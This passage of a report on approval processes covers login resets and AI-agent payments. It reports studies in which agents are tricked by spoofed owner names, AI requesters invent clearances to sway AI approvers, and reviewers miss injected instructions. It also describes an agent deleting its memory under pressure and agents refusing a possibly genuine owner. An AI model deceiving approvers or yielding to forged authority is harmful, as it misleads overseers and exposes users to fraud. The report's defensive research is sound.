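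Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a more general approach. It sends the approval request to a separate device, so an agent can't approve its own request by answering in its own chat. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, published the standard in 2021, and companies already use it to approve individual agent actions.

As Kodathala and colleagues describe it, CIBA offers less than AP2 in two other ways. The approval produces a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, and the user doesn't sign the details of the request. The system making the request supplies those details, so if it passes on text from a compromised agent, the user is again approving the agent's description, even though it appears on a different screen.

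Microsoft's design for agent approvals was the strongest outside design that Kodathala and colleagues tested. Its digest covers the whole action, each approval works once, and a language model's output can't count as a human approval. But it leaves the approval card and any limit on the number of requests to the company that installs it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, has a form for asking users questions, but the form isn't tied to an action. In one test, the user would have seen identical requests for a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another. Under the MCP specification, developers are already supposed to handle sensitive requests by a different route, so anyone who uses the form for approvals is partly at fault.

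These standards may change soon. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, announced work on how agents should prove their identity and authority. Its payments group is starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a format for recording what a user authorised. The group will still evaluate both and develop them further, according to *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*.

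### What a valid signature can't prove

A signature identifies a device, not the person holding it. If a help desk lets a caller register his own phone as an employee's, that phone can produce valid approvals. The proof for ASU assumes that only the rightful owner can register the first passkey, and a company has to ensure this through its own procedures, including account recovery.

An authorized person using the correct device may still have been deceived. A bank customer who believes a fraudster's story can see the correct amount and payee and still approve the payment. New EU payment rules would, under certain conditions, require banks to refund customers tricked by a fraudster posing as the bank. Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted the rules on 29 October. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*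 (2026) reports that the European Parliament is due to hold its final vote on 14 December.

The accounts employee has the same problem with the agent's supplier payment. The details that his phone signs don't include the reason the agent gives him to approve it, "Finance has already cleared it." The signature would be just as valid if the agent had made that up.

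## Can an AI system act as the approver?

An AI system can be a good approver when it sees what an action does and someone can undo the result, but it is much worse when the decision depends on who is asking or on a claim it can't check.

### Why organisations use AI approvers

The main reason to use an AI system as the approver is the volume of requests. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking a person to approve every command does not scale. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. This mode is now the built-in default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

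Help desks also want to save money, and an AI assistant can handle many conversations at once, at any hour, for far less than a worker's wage. In March 2026, Meta announced such an assistant for Facebook and Instagram that would help users "resolve account problems" (Tangermann, 2026, *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*).

An AI approver also has no career to protect, so it can apply the same check to the chief executive and a new intern.

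### The Instagram account takeovers

Attackers soon used Meta's assistant to take over other people's Instagram accounts. They asked it to send a code or reset link to an email address that wasn't the owner's, and the system sent it. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that Meta notified at least 20,225 people. The attacks ran from about 17 April until early June, so the attackers took over more than 400 accounts a day on average.

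Meta says in its breach notice that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blames a bug in separate code, which failed to compare the new address with the one on file. If that is right, the case is weak evidence that AI models are gullible, because the failure was in ordinary software. But the assistant did not make up for the missing check.

Human help desks can fail just as consistently. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, staff at three phone companies made every SIM swap callers requested. But each caller had to spend time on the phone with an employee, whereas attackers could use Meta's assistant around the clock. Whittaker reports that the resets worked only on accounts without two-factor authentication, so a second proof of identity still protected the other accounts. Meta has since disabled the assistant and removed the code that let it reset accounts.

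Other support assistants have also accepted false identities. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, summarises tests by Inti De Ceukelaire of the security company Intigriti. By forging a sender address, De Ceukelaire got a chatbot to treat him as a genuine customer and send what was effectively a phishing email from the company's address. His tests of customer-service chatbots earned him more than $50,000 in rewards for reporting flaws, so the companies presumably agreed that the flaws were real.

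### Agents that accepted a name as proof

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, a chat service and control of their own computers. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks looking for the agents' weaknesses. Each agent had an owner with authority over it, so an obvious attack was to pose as the owner.

One researcher impersonated an AI agent's owner by changing a chat display name to the owner's. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent detected that the account's permanent ID was wrong and refused. When the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name, the agent accepted the name as proof of ownership. It then deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave the researcher administrative access.

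The agent had made the right check in the first channel, but neither the check nor its earlier suspicion carried over to the second. A human worker who had just refused an impostor would probably be wary of the next call. An AI approver has only the history that its software supplies, so an impostor who fails once may be able to try again without the approver knowing about the first attempt. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions. Having ordinary software compare the IDs before the request reaches the model would be safer still.

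The two agents that tried to confirm their owner's identity through the account in doubt also wrongly treated each other's agreement as reassurance. Both ran on the same model and trusted the same chat account, so the second opinion added almost nothing, much like the approval of an IRS manager who knew only what the employee had told him.

These two agents also rejected every other proof that the supposed owner offered. One objected that accepting them would mean "letting you define what counts as proof". The reasoning was sound, but an owner who really had lost his accounts would have had no way to regain access.

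AI agents can also give in to social pressure. One had published researchers' names without their consent, and a researcher it had named used this to press it for more and more amends. It deleted parts of its memory, agreed to leave the server and stopped answering people who had nothing to do with the dispute. An AI approver could give in to a distressed caller in the same way a kind help-desk worker might.

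The agents resisted cruder tricks. One refused more than 14 variations of a message that used fake administrator tags to claim authority, and several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. Shapira and colleagues report individual cases that show how an AI approver might fail. We can't use these cases to estimate how often one would fail, because the paper gives no success rates and nobody had designed the agents as approvers.

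### What happens when one AI asks another for approval

Smith and colleagues measured how often AI approvers give way to other AI agents. Three of their five test environments had a requester and an approver:

- **Privacy review:** an operations agent submits a new product feature, and a compliance agent checks it against the company's data protection policy.
- **Code review:** a code author submits software with a hidden flaw, and a reviewer can run tests that reveal it.
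- **Methodology review:** a report writer submits a scientific draft that departs from its registered plan, and a reviewer compares the two.

In the other two environments, agents negotiated a meeting time or did research together as equals, so neither had to approve the other's request.

In an experiment, six AI models took turns as the requester and three as the approver, and every submission had a fault that justified rejection. Approvers approved about 8% of submissions when the requester was told to present its case neutrally and accept the decision, and about 40% when it was told to win approval using any claims, including invented ones.

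Instructions to deceive raised approvals by 31 percentage points, instructions to persuade by 19 and instructions to threaten by 6. The researchers decided which instructions each requester received, so they can attribute these increases to the instructions together with the rules that came with them. Under those rules, a neutral requester had to stop at the first decision, while the others could keep arguing after a refusal, sending up to four messages in all.

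Letting the requester ask again seems to have mattered a lot. By the approver's first reply, deception had raised approvals by only 5 points. A company could probably remove much of the risk by making the first refusal final, although a requester with only one chance might argue harder from the start.

### Did the false claims cause the approvals?

Requesters instructed to deceive made at least one false claim in 79% of runs. One said the data protection officer had completed an assessment that nobody had started, a claim much like "finance has already cleared it". Another claimed to be forwarding a "binding compliance override" from that officer.

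Approvers said yes in 43% of the runs with a false claim and 27% of those without. The rate was 44% when the requester later admitted that its claim was false and 40% when it didn't. The researchers assigned the instructions but didn't assign which runs would include a false claim. As they point out, the comparison is observational, so it doesn't show that lying caused the 16-point difference.

Nearly half of the runs without a false claim came from one requester, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused to take part in the deception in 69% of its runs and rarely won approval. Among the four requesters with enough runs of both kinds, each had an approval rate 6 to 13 points higher when it made a false claim. So lying probably helped, but by less than the overall figures suggest.

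The 27% isn't a rate for honest requests either. In code review, requesters often made claims about how the software would run that no document confirmed or contradicted. The researchers did not count these claims as false, but approvers often relied on them.

### Which approvers gave way

The approver's model and the type of review made a large difference. The table shows how much instructions to deceive changed the approval rate, averaged over the six requesters.

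| Approver | Privacy review | Code review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −2 points | +30 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | +53 points | +41 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +60 points | +23 points |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was harder to deceive in privacy reviews than in code review, possibly because requesters' claims in code review were harder to check against documents. A company that tested it only on privacy reviews would have thought it nearly impossible to deceive.

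In 62% of the approvals that requesters won when instructed to deceive, the approver changed its rating of an issue's severity. An approver can therefore examine the evidence properly, find the fault and still let the requester persuade it to call the fault minor.

These results show little sign that an AI approver is easier to mislead when the same company made the requester, although one worry is that the two may share weaknesses. In privacy review, GPT-5.4 raised GPT-5.4 mini's approvals by 82 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro raised them by 83 and Kimi K2.6 by 80. Using an approver from a different company may therefore do little good if that approver accepts claims it hasn't checked.

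The approvers were much better at resisting threats. When they rejected a request after a threat, they named the pressure 80% of the time and said 77% of the time that it had no bearing on the decision. This is some evidence that an AI approver would stand up to a bullying executive. However, the executive's false claim that the security team had already agreed might work better than his anger.

The approvers in these tests were not the strongest models available, and the researchers had switched off their step-by-step reasoning. A newer approver with reasoning turned on could do considerably better. The requesters were also unusually determined, because their instructions were to do whatever it took.

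### Reviewing an agent's commands

Automated permission review for coding agents has a better record. Claude Code's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not tool results. That should make it harder for instructions hidden in a web page to influence the reviewer directly. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the reviewer misses 17% of real actions in which an agent went too far.

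The human testers in Anthropic's experiment missed 86% of the dangerous commands. The two tests used different actions, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But the gap is wide enough that I expect the software to do better than a typical user who has been approving requests for hours.

However, the reviewer's verdict can depend on where an instruction appears. *Ajar* (2026) put instructions for particular tool calls in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent receives from its software, and auto mode refused some of the calls. When the same instructions were in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call presented to it. This is reasonable if the user really wants the action, but anyone who can write in the user's place may gain the user's authority.

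A reviewer that reads only the command can also miss effects that depend on the project. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a command meant to remove old build files deletes the source code and its history, because a file in that project defines what the command does.

Their system, Caper, shows the approver what a command does before the result becomes permanent:

1. Caper saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace.
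2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and holds back the output.
3. It writes a short report of the effects, such as changed files, attempts to connect to the internet and any reading of stored passwords.
4. An AI approver compares the report with the user's task.
5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changes. If not, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

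The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six other systems. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command, and Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of these. On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for the others.

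Caper and auto mode used the same AI model as the approver in these tests, so a more capable model can't explain Caper's advantage. The most likely explanation is that Caper's approver had better evidence. This fits Kodathala and colleagues' test, in which 15 models caught far more attacks when they saw the trusted card than when they saw the agent's description.

Like Zhong and colleagues' temporary area for file changes, Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated workspace, such as a completed payment.

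Strict settings can also block legitimate actions. In *Parallax* (2026), an automated reviewer blocked none of 50 legitimate actions under its default settings and 18 of them under its strictest. In 14 of those 18 cases, a component trained to spot prompt injections in text mistook an ordinary action for an attack and reported 100% confidence. A company that sends only uncertain cases to a person would have missed those mistakes. If a reviewer blocks a third of normal work, users will probably switch it off.

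### Which decisions an AI approver should make

The evidence best supports letting an AI approver decide on reversible changes in an isolated workspace, provided it sees their actual effects. It can read a full report on the five-hundredth command as carefully as on the first. It will still approve some harmful changes, so the company needs to be able to restore what it loses.

For irreversible actions, an AI approver is more useful as a first reviewer that can refuse a request or pass it to a person. The person still has to decide well, which participants in Yan's experiment often failed to do.

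The evidence doesn't support letting an AI model decide by conversation whether someone owns an account. An AI help desk can take the request, explain the procedure and start it. Separate software should then check the proof of ownership and send any reset link only to an address already on file. If the help desk can't change that address or skip the check, a caller gains little by fooling it.

An AI approver can likewise reasonably refuse the supplier payment when there is no record that finance cleared it, but it shouldn't approve the payment solely because the requesting agent says finance did. Where a company can state the rule exactly, such as requiring a matching account number or a recorded clearance, ordinary software should apply it, since no argument can change the result.

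A company also needs to watch for the same flaw repeating across thousands of conversations. Meta said its system should never have sent a reset link to an unregistered address, so an automatic count of such links could have triggered an alarm at the first one. Instead, the attacks ran for about seven weeks.

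## How should an organisation put an approval process together?

An organisation should settle as many requests as it can with fixed rules and have people review only the few that remain. An approver can phone somebody about each request when there are ten a day, but will skim them when there are 300. Every check that stops impostors also turns away or delays some genuine colleagues.

### Which requests need a person

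*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes sorting an agent's actions in three steps. Software blocks anything on a deny list, then lets through anything on an allow list, and a person decides on the rest. To write the lists, a company asks whether it can undo the action and how much damage a mistake would do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a middle tier for medium-risk actions, where the software notifies the user and gives them a short time, such as 30 seconds, to cancel.

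The same tiers suit a help desk. The examples below are suggestions, and a company would set the boundaries between tiers according to the losses it could tolerate.

| Tier | Login example | Agent example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow and record | An employee uses a spare key to replace a lost one | The agent reads an invoice |
| Go ahead, but alert someone who can cancel | An employee logs in on a new laptop with an existing key | The agent schedules a regular payment to a known supplier |
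| Ask a person | An employee has lost every key | The agent wants to pay a new supplier |
| Never | A caller wants an administrator's login reset by phone | The supplier's bank details changed this week |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also suggests that software could learn the tiers from the user, for example by allowing web searches without asking if the user has always approved them. This is fine for web searches but risky as a general method, because people approve nearly everything, often out of habit, and software that learned from them would soon allow nearly everything too.

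Actions in the "never" tier have to stay blocked even when the request is genuine. For example, the auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code has a category of "hard denies", which includes sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

A company can often move an action to a lower tier by making it reversible. For example, it can keep deleted files in a recoverable folder, or hold payments for a single run at the end of the day. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether the user can undo an action, a factor practitioners already consider when they decide.

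Software can also handle some of the harder cases. Hossain and colleagues' monitor blocked any action that broke the user's restrictions or that it couldn't assess. Two AI agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacks without the monitor, and in 6 and 7 with it. Using the monitor, each agent completed only four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

But when the monitor had access to only part of the agent's activity, blocking every uncertain case cut the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues propose sending those cases to a person instead, with a note of what evidence is missing. That seems a better use of an approver's time than confirming what software has already established.

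### What 1,000 requests would cost

Suppose an accounts department gets 1,000 requests from agents, five of them malicious. The table uses the error rates of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers to compare the plain prompt with the richer screen, which connects the action to the relevant earlier steps.

| | Plain prompt | Richer screen |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests approved, out of 5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
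| Legitimate requests refused, out of 995 | 83 | 141 |
| Approver's time | 4.5 hours | 9.2 hours |

For example, volunteers approved 24.2% of forbidden requests on the richer screen, which is about 1.2 out of five. The times are the median decision time multiplied by 1,000, so they are probably too low, since a few slow decisions can add a lot to the total.

The richer screen stops about 1.5 more malicious requests, but it also makes 58 more wrongful refusals and takes almost five more hours of work. If an hour of work costs $50 and sorting out a wrongful refusal costs $20, the richer screen costs about $1,400 more. It pays for itself if a malicious request would do more than about $900 of damage, as many false supplier payments would.

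With either screen, only about one in 38 refusals stops something malicious. Approvers who keep hearing that they delayed a colleague unnecessarily may well stop refusing.

If software first settles 900 of the requests and passes on the riskiest 100, including all five malicious ones, reviewing those 100 with the richer screen takes 55 minutes and produces about 13 wrongful refusals. About 1.2 malicious requests still get through. If the software wrongly allows one of the five, the expected number that get through rises to about two, because nobody reviews that request. A company should therefore test its "allow" rules at least as thoroughly as it tests its approvers.

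### Why real approvers would probably miss more

Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were forbidden, compared with one in 200 in this example. People become much worse at finding things that rarely appear. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

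The effect also appears in office work. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave people 300 simulated work emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. They call this a "prevalence paradox", because software that removes most attacks leaves people worse at spotting the rest.

Nobody knows how far the volunteers' 24.2% would rise in a real accounts department. Reading a payment request differs from searching an X-ray image, but a fourfold increase would take the rate to 97%. The 1.2 in the table is therefore optimistic. Removing harmless requests from the queue should help, since it raises the malicious share from one in 200 to one in 20.

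Telling people to slow down probably won't solve the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets, including having them work in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and those also caused more false alarms.

Mixing test items into ordinary work looks more practical. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. The students found more of the Ts when the researchers added 50 extra displays with feedback, and false alarms stayed rare. Airports already do something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

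The tests mostly helped people detect targets like those in the tests, so a fake invoice is unlikely to prepare anyone for a false login reset. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that test items did not improve detection over having a second reader.

### How many requests to allow

No study has established how many requests a person can judge well in a day, but a company can set an initial daily limit based on the time available. An approver with half an hour a day can read about 54 requests at 33 seconds each, and fewer if he has to phone anyone. The company can then mix in test requests and lower the limit if he catches fewer of them late in the day.

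It also has to stop a requester from using up that allowance. By default, Kodathala and colleagues' gateway merges identical retries, limits each session to six calls a minute and allows each user three open requests across all sessions. Flooding still worked about half the time in their simulations, so these limits need to be combined with rules that keep the worst actions from reaching the approver.

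A help desk should count failed calls by account, so that an impostor can't reset the count by hanging up and reaching another worker. After, say, three failed calls, it should close only the telephone route and let the employee use a spare key or come in. If it froze the account completely, anyone could lock out a colleague by failing on purpose.

### When a second approver helps

Suppose each of two approvers wrongly approves a bad request with probability p. The chance that both do so is:

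p² + r·p(1 − p)

Here r is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always make the same mistakes. The p² is the chance that both would fail if their errors were independent, and the rest is the chance added by their shared mistakes.

If each approver misses 20% of bad requests, and r is the correlation between their errors, both miss 4% when r is 0, 12% when r is 0.5, and 20% when r is 1, at which point the second approver adds nothing. Two people are likely to make the same mistakes if they read the same misleading description, or if one sees that the other has already approved.

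The first person to check something can easily influence the second, as hospital medication checks show. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021) followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine to children. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses. Only 36 of these got an independent check, and for 92.5% the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

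These required double checks were not significantly linked to fewer errors, and they took an average of 6.4 minutes each. Nurses who double-checked when they didn't have to made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful anyway. The study included too few independent checks to show whether they work.

Habit partly explains this. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* reports that the required second signature on the children's wards studied was "performative at best". One nurse said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An accounts employee could easily think the same about a regular supplier.

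*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available colleague got in the way of double-checking. It recommends reserving independent checks for higher-risk situations and giving staff the time to do them. Companies often require two people to release a large payment, but good measurements of how much fraud this prevents are hard to find.

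A second approver also has to be good at the job. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on the dangerous commands it had shown to 1,053 human testers. The software missed 116, the testers missed 910, and 110 got past both. Adding the software to the human check would have prevented 800 bad approvals, while adding the human check to the software would have prevented six. Their errors were only weakly correlated (about 0.09), but the humans caught too few commands to add much.

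Requiring two approvals also increases wrongful refusals. If each person independently refuses 14% of legitimate requests, about 26% of them will fail to get both approvals. So it makes sense to require a second approver only for actions that could do serious, permanent damage. That person should get the facts from a different source and decide before learning what the first approver decided.

### What a delay can achieve

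A delay helps only if somebody does something useful with it. An employee who has to wait 30 seconds before clicking "approve" may just wait without checking anything. But if a payment is held for two hours and finance gets an alert, someone who knows the request is fake has a chance to stop it.

The length of the delay should therefore depend on how soon people read their alerts. If 60% of finance staff read an alert within an hour, a one-hour hold can stop at most about 60% of the false payments that reach it. The 30-second window in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suits a user who is watching the screen, but not a finance manager in a meeting.

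A delay also makes it harder for a caller to exploit urgency, since the worker can finish the call and think. There is little direct evidence on how much fraud such holds prevent, though, and they make an employee who can't log in wait longer. A company could lend that employee a temporary account with very limited access in the meantime.

The alert should name the exact action and make it easy to object. NIST's example is a button that quickly disables a wrongly added login device. The alert must also go to an address that the requester couldn't have changed beforehand.

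### Exceptions without an easy way in

An exception should give someone a different way to prove the same thing. If an exception only waives the proof, impostors will ask for the exception. The company should arrange the alternative before anyone needs it, because a worker on the phone has no good way to tell whether a sad or urgent story is true.

Research offers little help with executives, contractors or emergencies, so the rules in this table are mostly a matter of judgement.

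| Situation | Arrangement made in advance | Why an impostor would claim it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost device | A spare key, stored separately | It removes the strongest proof |
| Executive | Two spare keys and a named contact for in-person recovery | Staff hesitate to refuse |
| Contractor | A phone number recorded at the start, a named employee who can confirm the contract, and an end date | Staff may not know the person |
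| Emergency | A sealed emergency account with limited powers, which alerts several people when anyone opens it | Urgency is a reason to skip checks |

The emergency account should be safe to open even if the emergency turns out to be false. It should expire within hours. The next day, someone who didn't open it should review what happened.

Standard identity checks also exclude some people entirely. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, interviewed 16 blind and low-vision people about American government services and analysed 219 Reddit posts. One participant lost access to his Social Security account because the system rejected every photo he took of his identity document, without telling him why in a way he could use. Another was stuck in a loop because leaving the login page to fetch an emailed code meant starting again, which generated a new code.

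These barriers make the process less secure as well as unfair. One participant had to say her Social Security number aloud in a public office because she couldn't read the screen. Others depended on the telephone, and one worried that voice cloning would make it unsafe. People who can't use the secure route find another way to get their benefits, often by sharing their details with a helper.

Sending everyone to an office isn't a solution either. In early 2025, the US Social Security Administration ended phone verification for many services while closing offices. After protests, it exempted some benefits. Oommen and Sharma cite an estimate that in 35 states, more than a tenth of older people would have to travel over 45 miles to their nearest office.

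They recommend offering several routes that don't all depend on sight or biometrics. An employer could let each new employee try a hardware key, a callback and an in-person check, and record which ones work for them. A blind employee may find a hardware key much easier to use than a document photo, and the key can also be more secure.

Some people will still need someone to vouch for them. NIST's *A.9 Use of Trusted Referees*, from an earlier edition of its guidelines, lets services use a trusted referee for people who can't meet the standard requirements. The employer should choose and record the referee beforehand, because an impostor can easily find an accomplice to vouch for them.

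### Protecting staff who refuse a superior

A worker who refuses an executive's request takes a personal risk to protect the company. The best evidence on this again comes from nursing, where Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work.

The easiest protection is to make refusal automatic. If the software gives a worker no way to reset an executive's login over the phone, she can truthfully say that she can't do it, and arguing with her is pointless. Where she does have a choice, the chief executive should tell all staff in writing that no one will be disciplined for following the procedure, even if the caller was genuine and lost a deal as a result.

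Managers have to support workers who follow the approval procedure, even when they refuse a request. Complaints about a refusal should go to someone other than the person whose request was refused. It would also help if executives sometimes went through the procedure themselves and thanked the worker for insisting on it.

### A complete design for a login reset

This design covers an employee who calls the help desk about a lost key. The 30-day and 24-hour limits are starting points that a company should adjust.

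1. The worker asks whether the caller has a spare key. If so, he uses it to register a replacement himself, and she has nothing to approve.
2. If not, she opens a request. Her screen shows recent changes to the account's contact details and any recent refusals, but no personal facts that she could let slip.
3. If the account can change other people's access, the software offers no telephone route. The employee has to appear in person or use the alternative recorded for him.
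4. For other accounts, she ends the call and rings the number on file. If the number has changed in the last 30 days, she uses the older one or a recorded alternative.
5. She reads out the exact request, which is to remove the lost key and add a new one, and asks whether he wants it.
6. If the account can move money or open customers' records, his manager also contacts him separately, without hearing the worker's conclusion first.
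7. The software creates a code for registering the new key, and the worker gives it to him on that call. The code works once and expires after ten minutes, which is NIST's limit for codes of this kind.
8. The software alerts the employee at every address on file, including recently replaced ones, and alerts his manager. Either of them can press a button that removes the new key and logs the account out everywhere.
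9. For 24 hours, the account can't change its contact details, add another key or approve payments.

An attacker who has taken over the employee's phone number could still pass the callback for an ordinary account. The alerts and the 24-hour limits would reduce the damage but wouldn't stop the attacker from reading the employee's email in the meantime. A company that can't accept this risk should extend the manager's check to every account.

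### A complete design for an agent's payment

In this design, the agent can prepare a payment but can't send money or record that finance has cleared it. Otherwise a hijacked agent could create evidence supporting its own request.

1. The agent submits the supplier, account number, amount and invoice to a separate payment program.
2. The program refuses the payment if the invoice is a duplicate or the supplier's bank details changed this week.
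3. It looks for finance's clearance in the finance system and ignores anything the agent says about it. If there is no record, it asks the responsible person in finance and waits.
4. If the payment is small, regular and cleared, and the running total is within its limit, the program schedules it without asking anyone else.
5. Otherwise, it shows the accounts employee the exact payment, who cleared it and when, and how it differs from earlier payments to the same supplier. The screen leaves out the agent's explanation.
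6. He approves or refuses it with his passkey. The approval covers only that payment and works once.
7. For a large payment or a new supplier, a second employee rings the supplier on a number from the signed contract and confirms the account. She doesn't see his decision until she has recorded her own.
8. The payment waits for the afternoon run. The person who cleared it gets an alert with the supplier and amount, and can stop it with one button.
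9. Before paying, the program checks that nothing has changed since the approval. It then pays once and records who approved what.

If the accounts employee refuses a payment, the agent can't resubmit it under a new description, and a person has to reopen it. The ban on paying into recently changed bank accounts will delay payments to some honest suppliers who have switched banks, so the company should tell suppliers about the ban and ask them to send new bank details well before an invoice is due.

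### How to test the result

An organisation should test the whole process with fake requests that can't do any harm, such as payments that the payment software cancels at the last step. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. Managers should use the results to fix the process rather than punish staff, because people who expect punishment will hide their mistakes.

The tests should include callers with plausible facts, agents that follow hidden instructions, and agents that claim a clearance nobody gave. They should also include genuine requests that look odd, such as one from an executive who has lost a key abroad. A few should put a wrong name in the clearance record to see whether approvers notice. Employees who use the exception routes, including blind employees, should try them with their own equipment.

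Some tests should stay hidden from the people who design the process, because testing it on unseen attacks gives much better evidence than fixing it against known attacks and running them again. Anthropic improved its automated reviewer after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, showed Anthropic a set of successful attacks. Apollo then tested the reviewer on a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. The improved version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

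Four measures cover most of what a company needs to know.

| Measure | What to count | Why it can mislead on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approvals | False requests that each approver passed, and those that got through the whole process | Refusing everything gives a perfect score |
| Wrongful refusals | Genuine requests that staff turned away | Approving everything gives a perfect score |
| Time | The approver's time and the requester's wait, including the slowest tenth | A fast process may have skipped its checks |
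| Exceptions granted | The share of requests that left the standard route, by reason and by worker | A low number may mean that people who needed one gave up |

A small test can make an approval process look safer than it is. If a help desk stops all 20 fake calls in a test, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. It would take about 60 calls without a failure to lower that upper limit to 5%.

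The organisation should also track the share of resets handled as exceptions between tests. If it rises from 2% to 20%, either the standard route has stopped working for many employees or callers have learned which story lets them bypass it. Phoning a sample of the employees recorded in those exceptions, on their older numbers, would help show which explanation is right.
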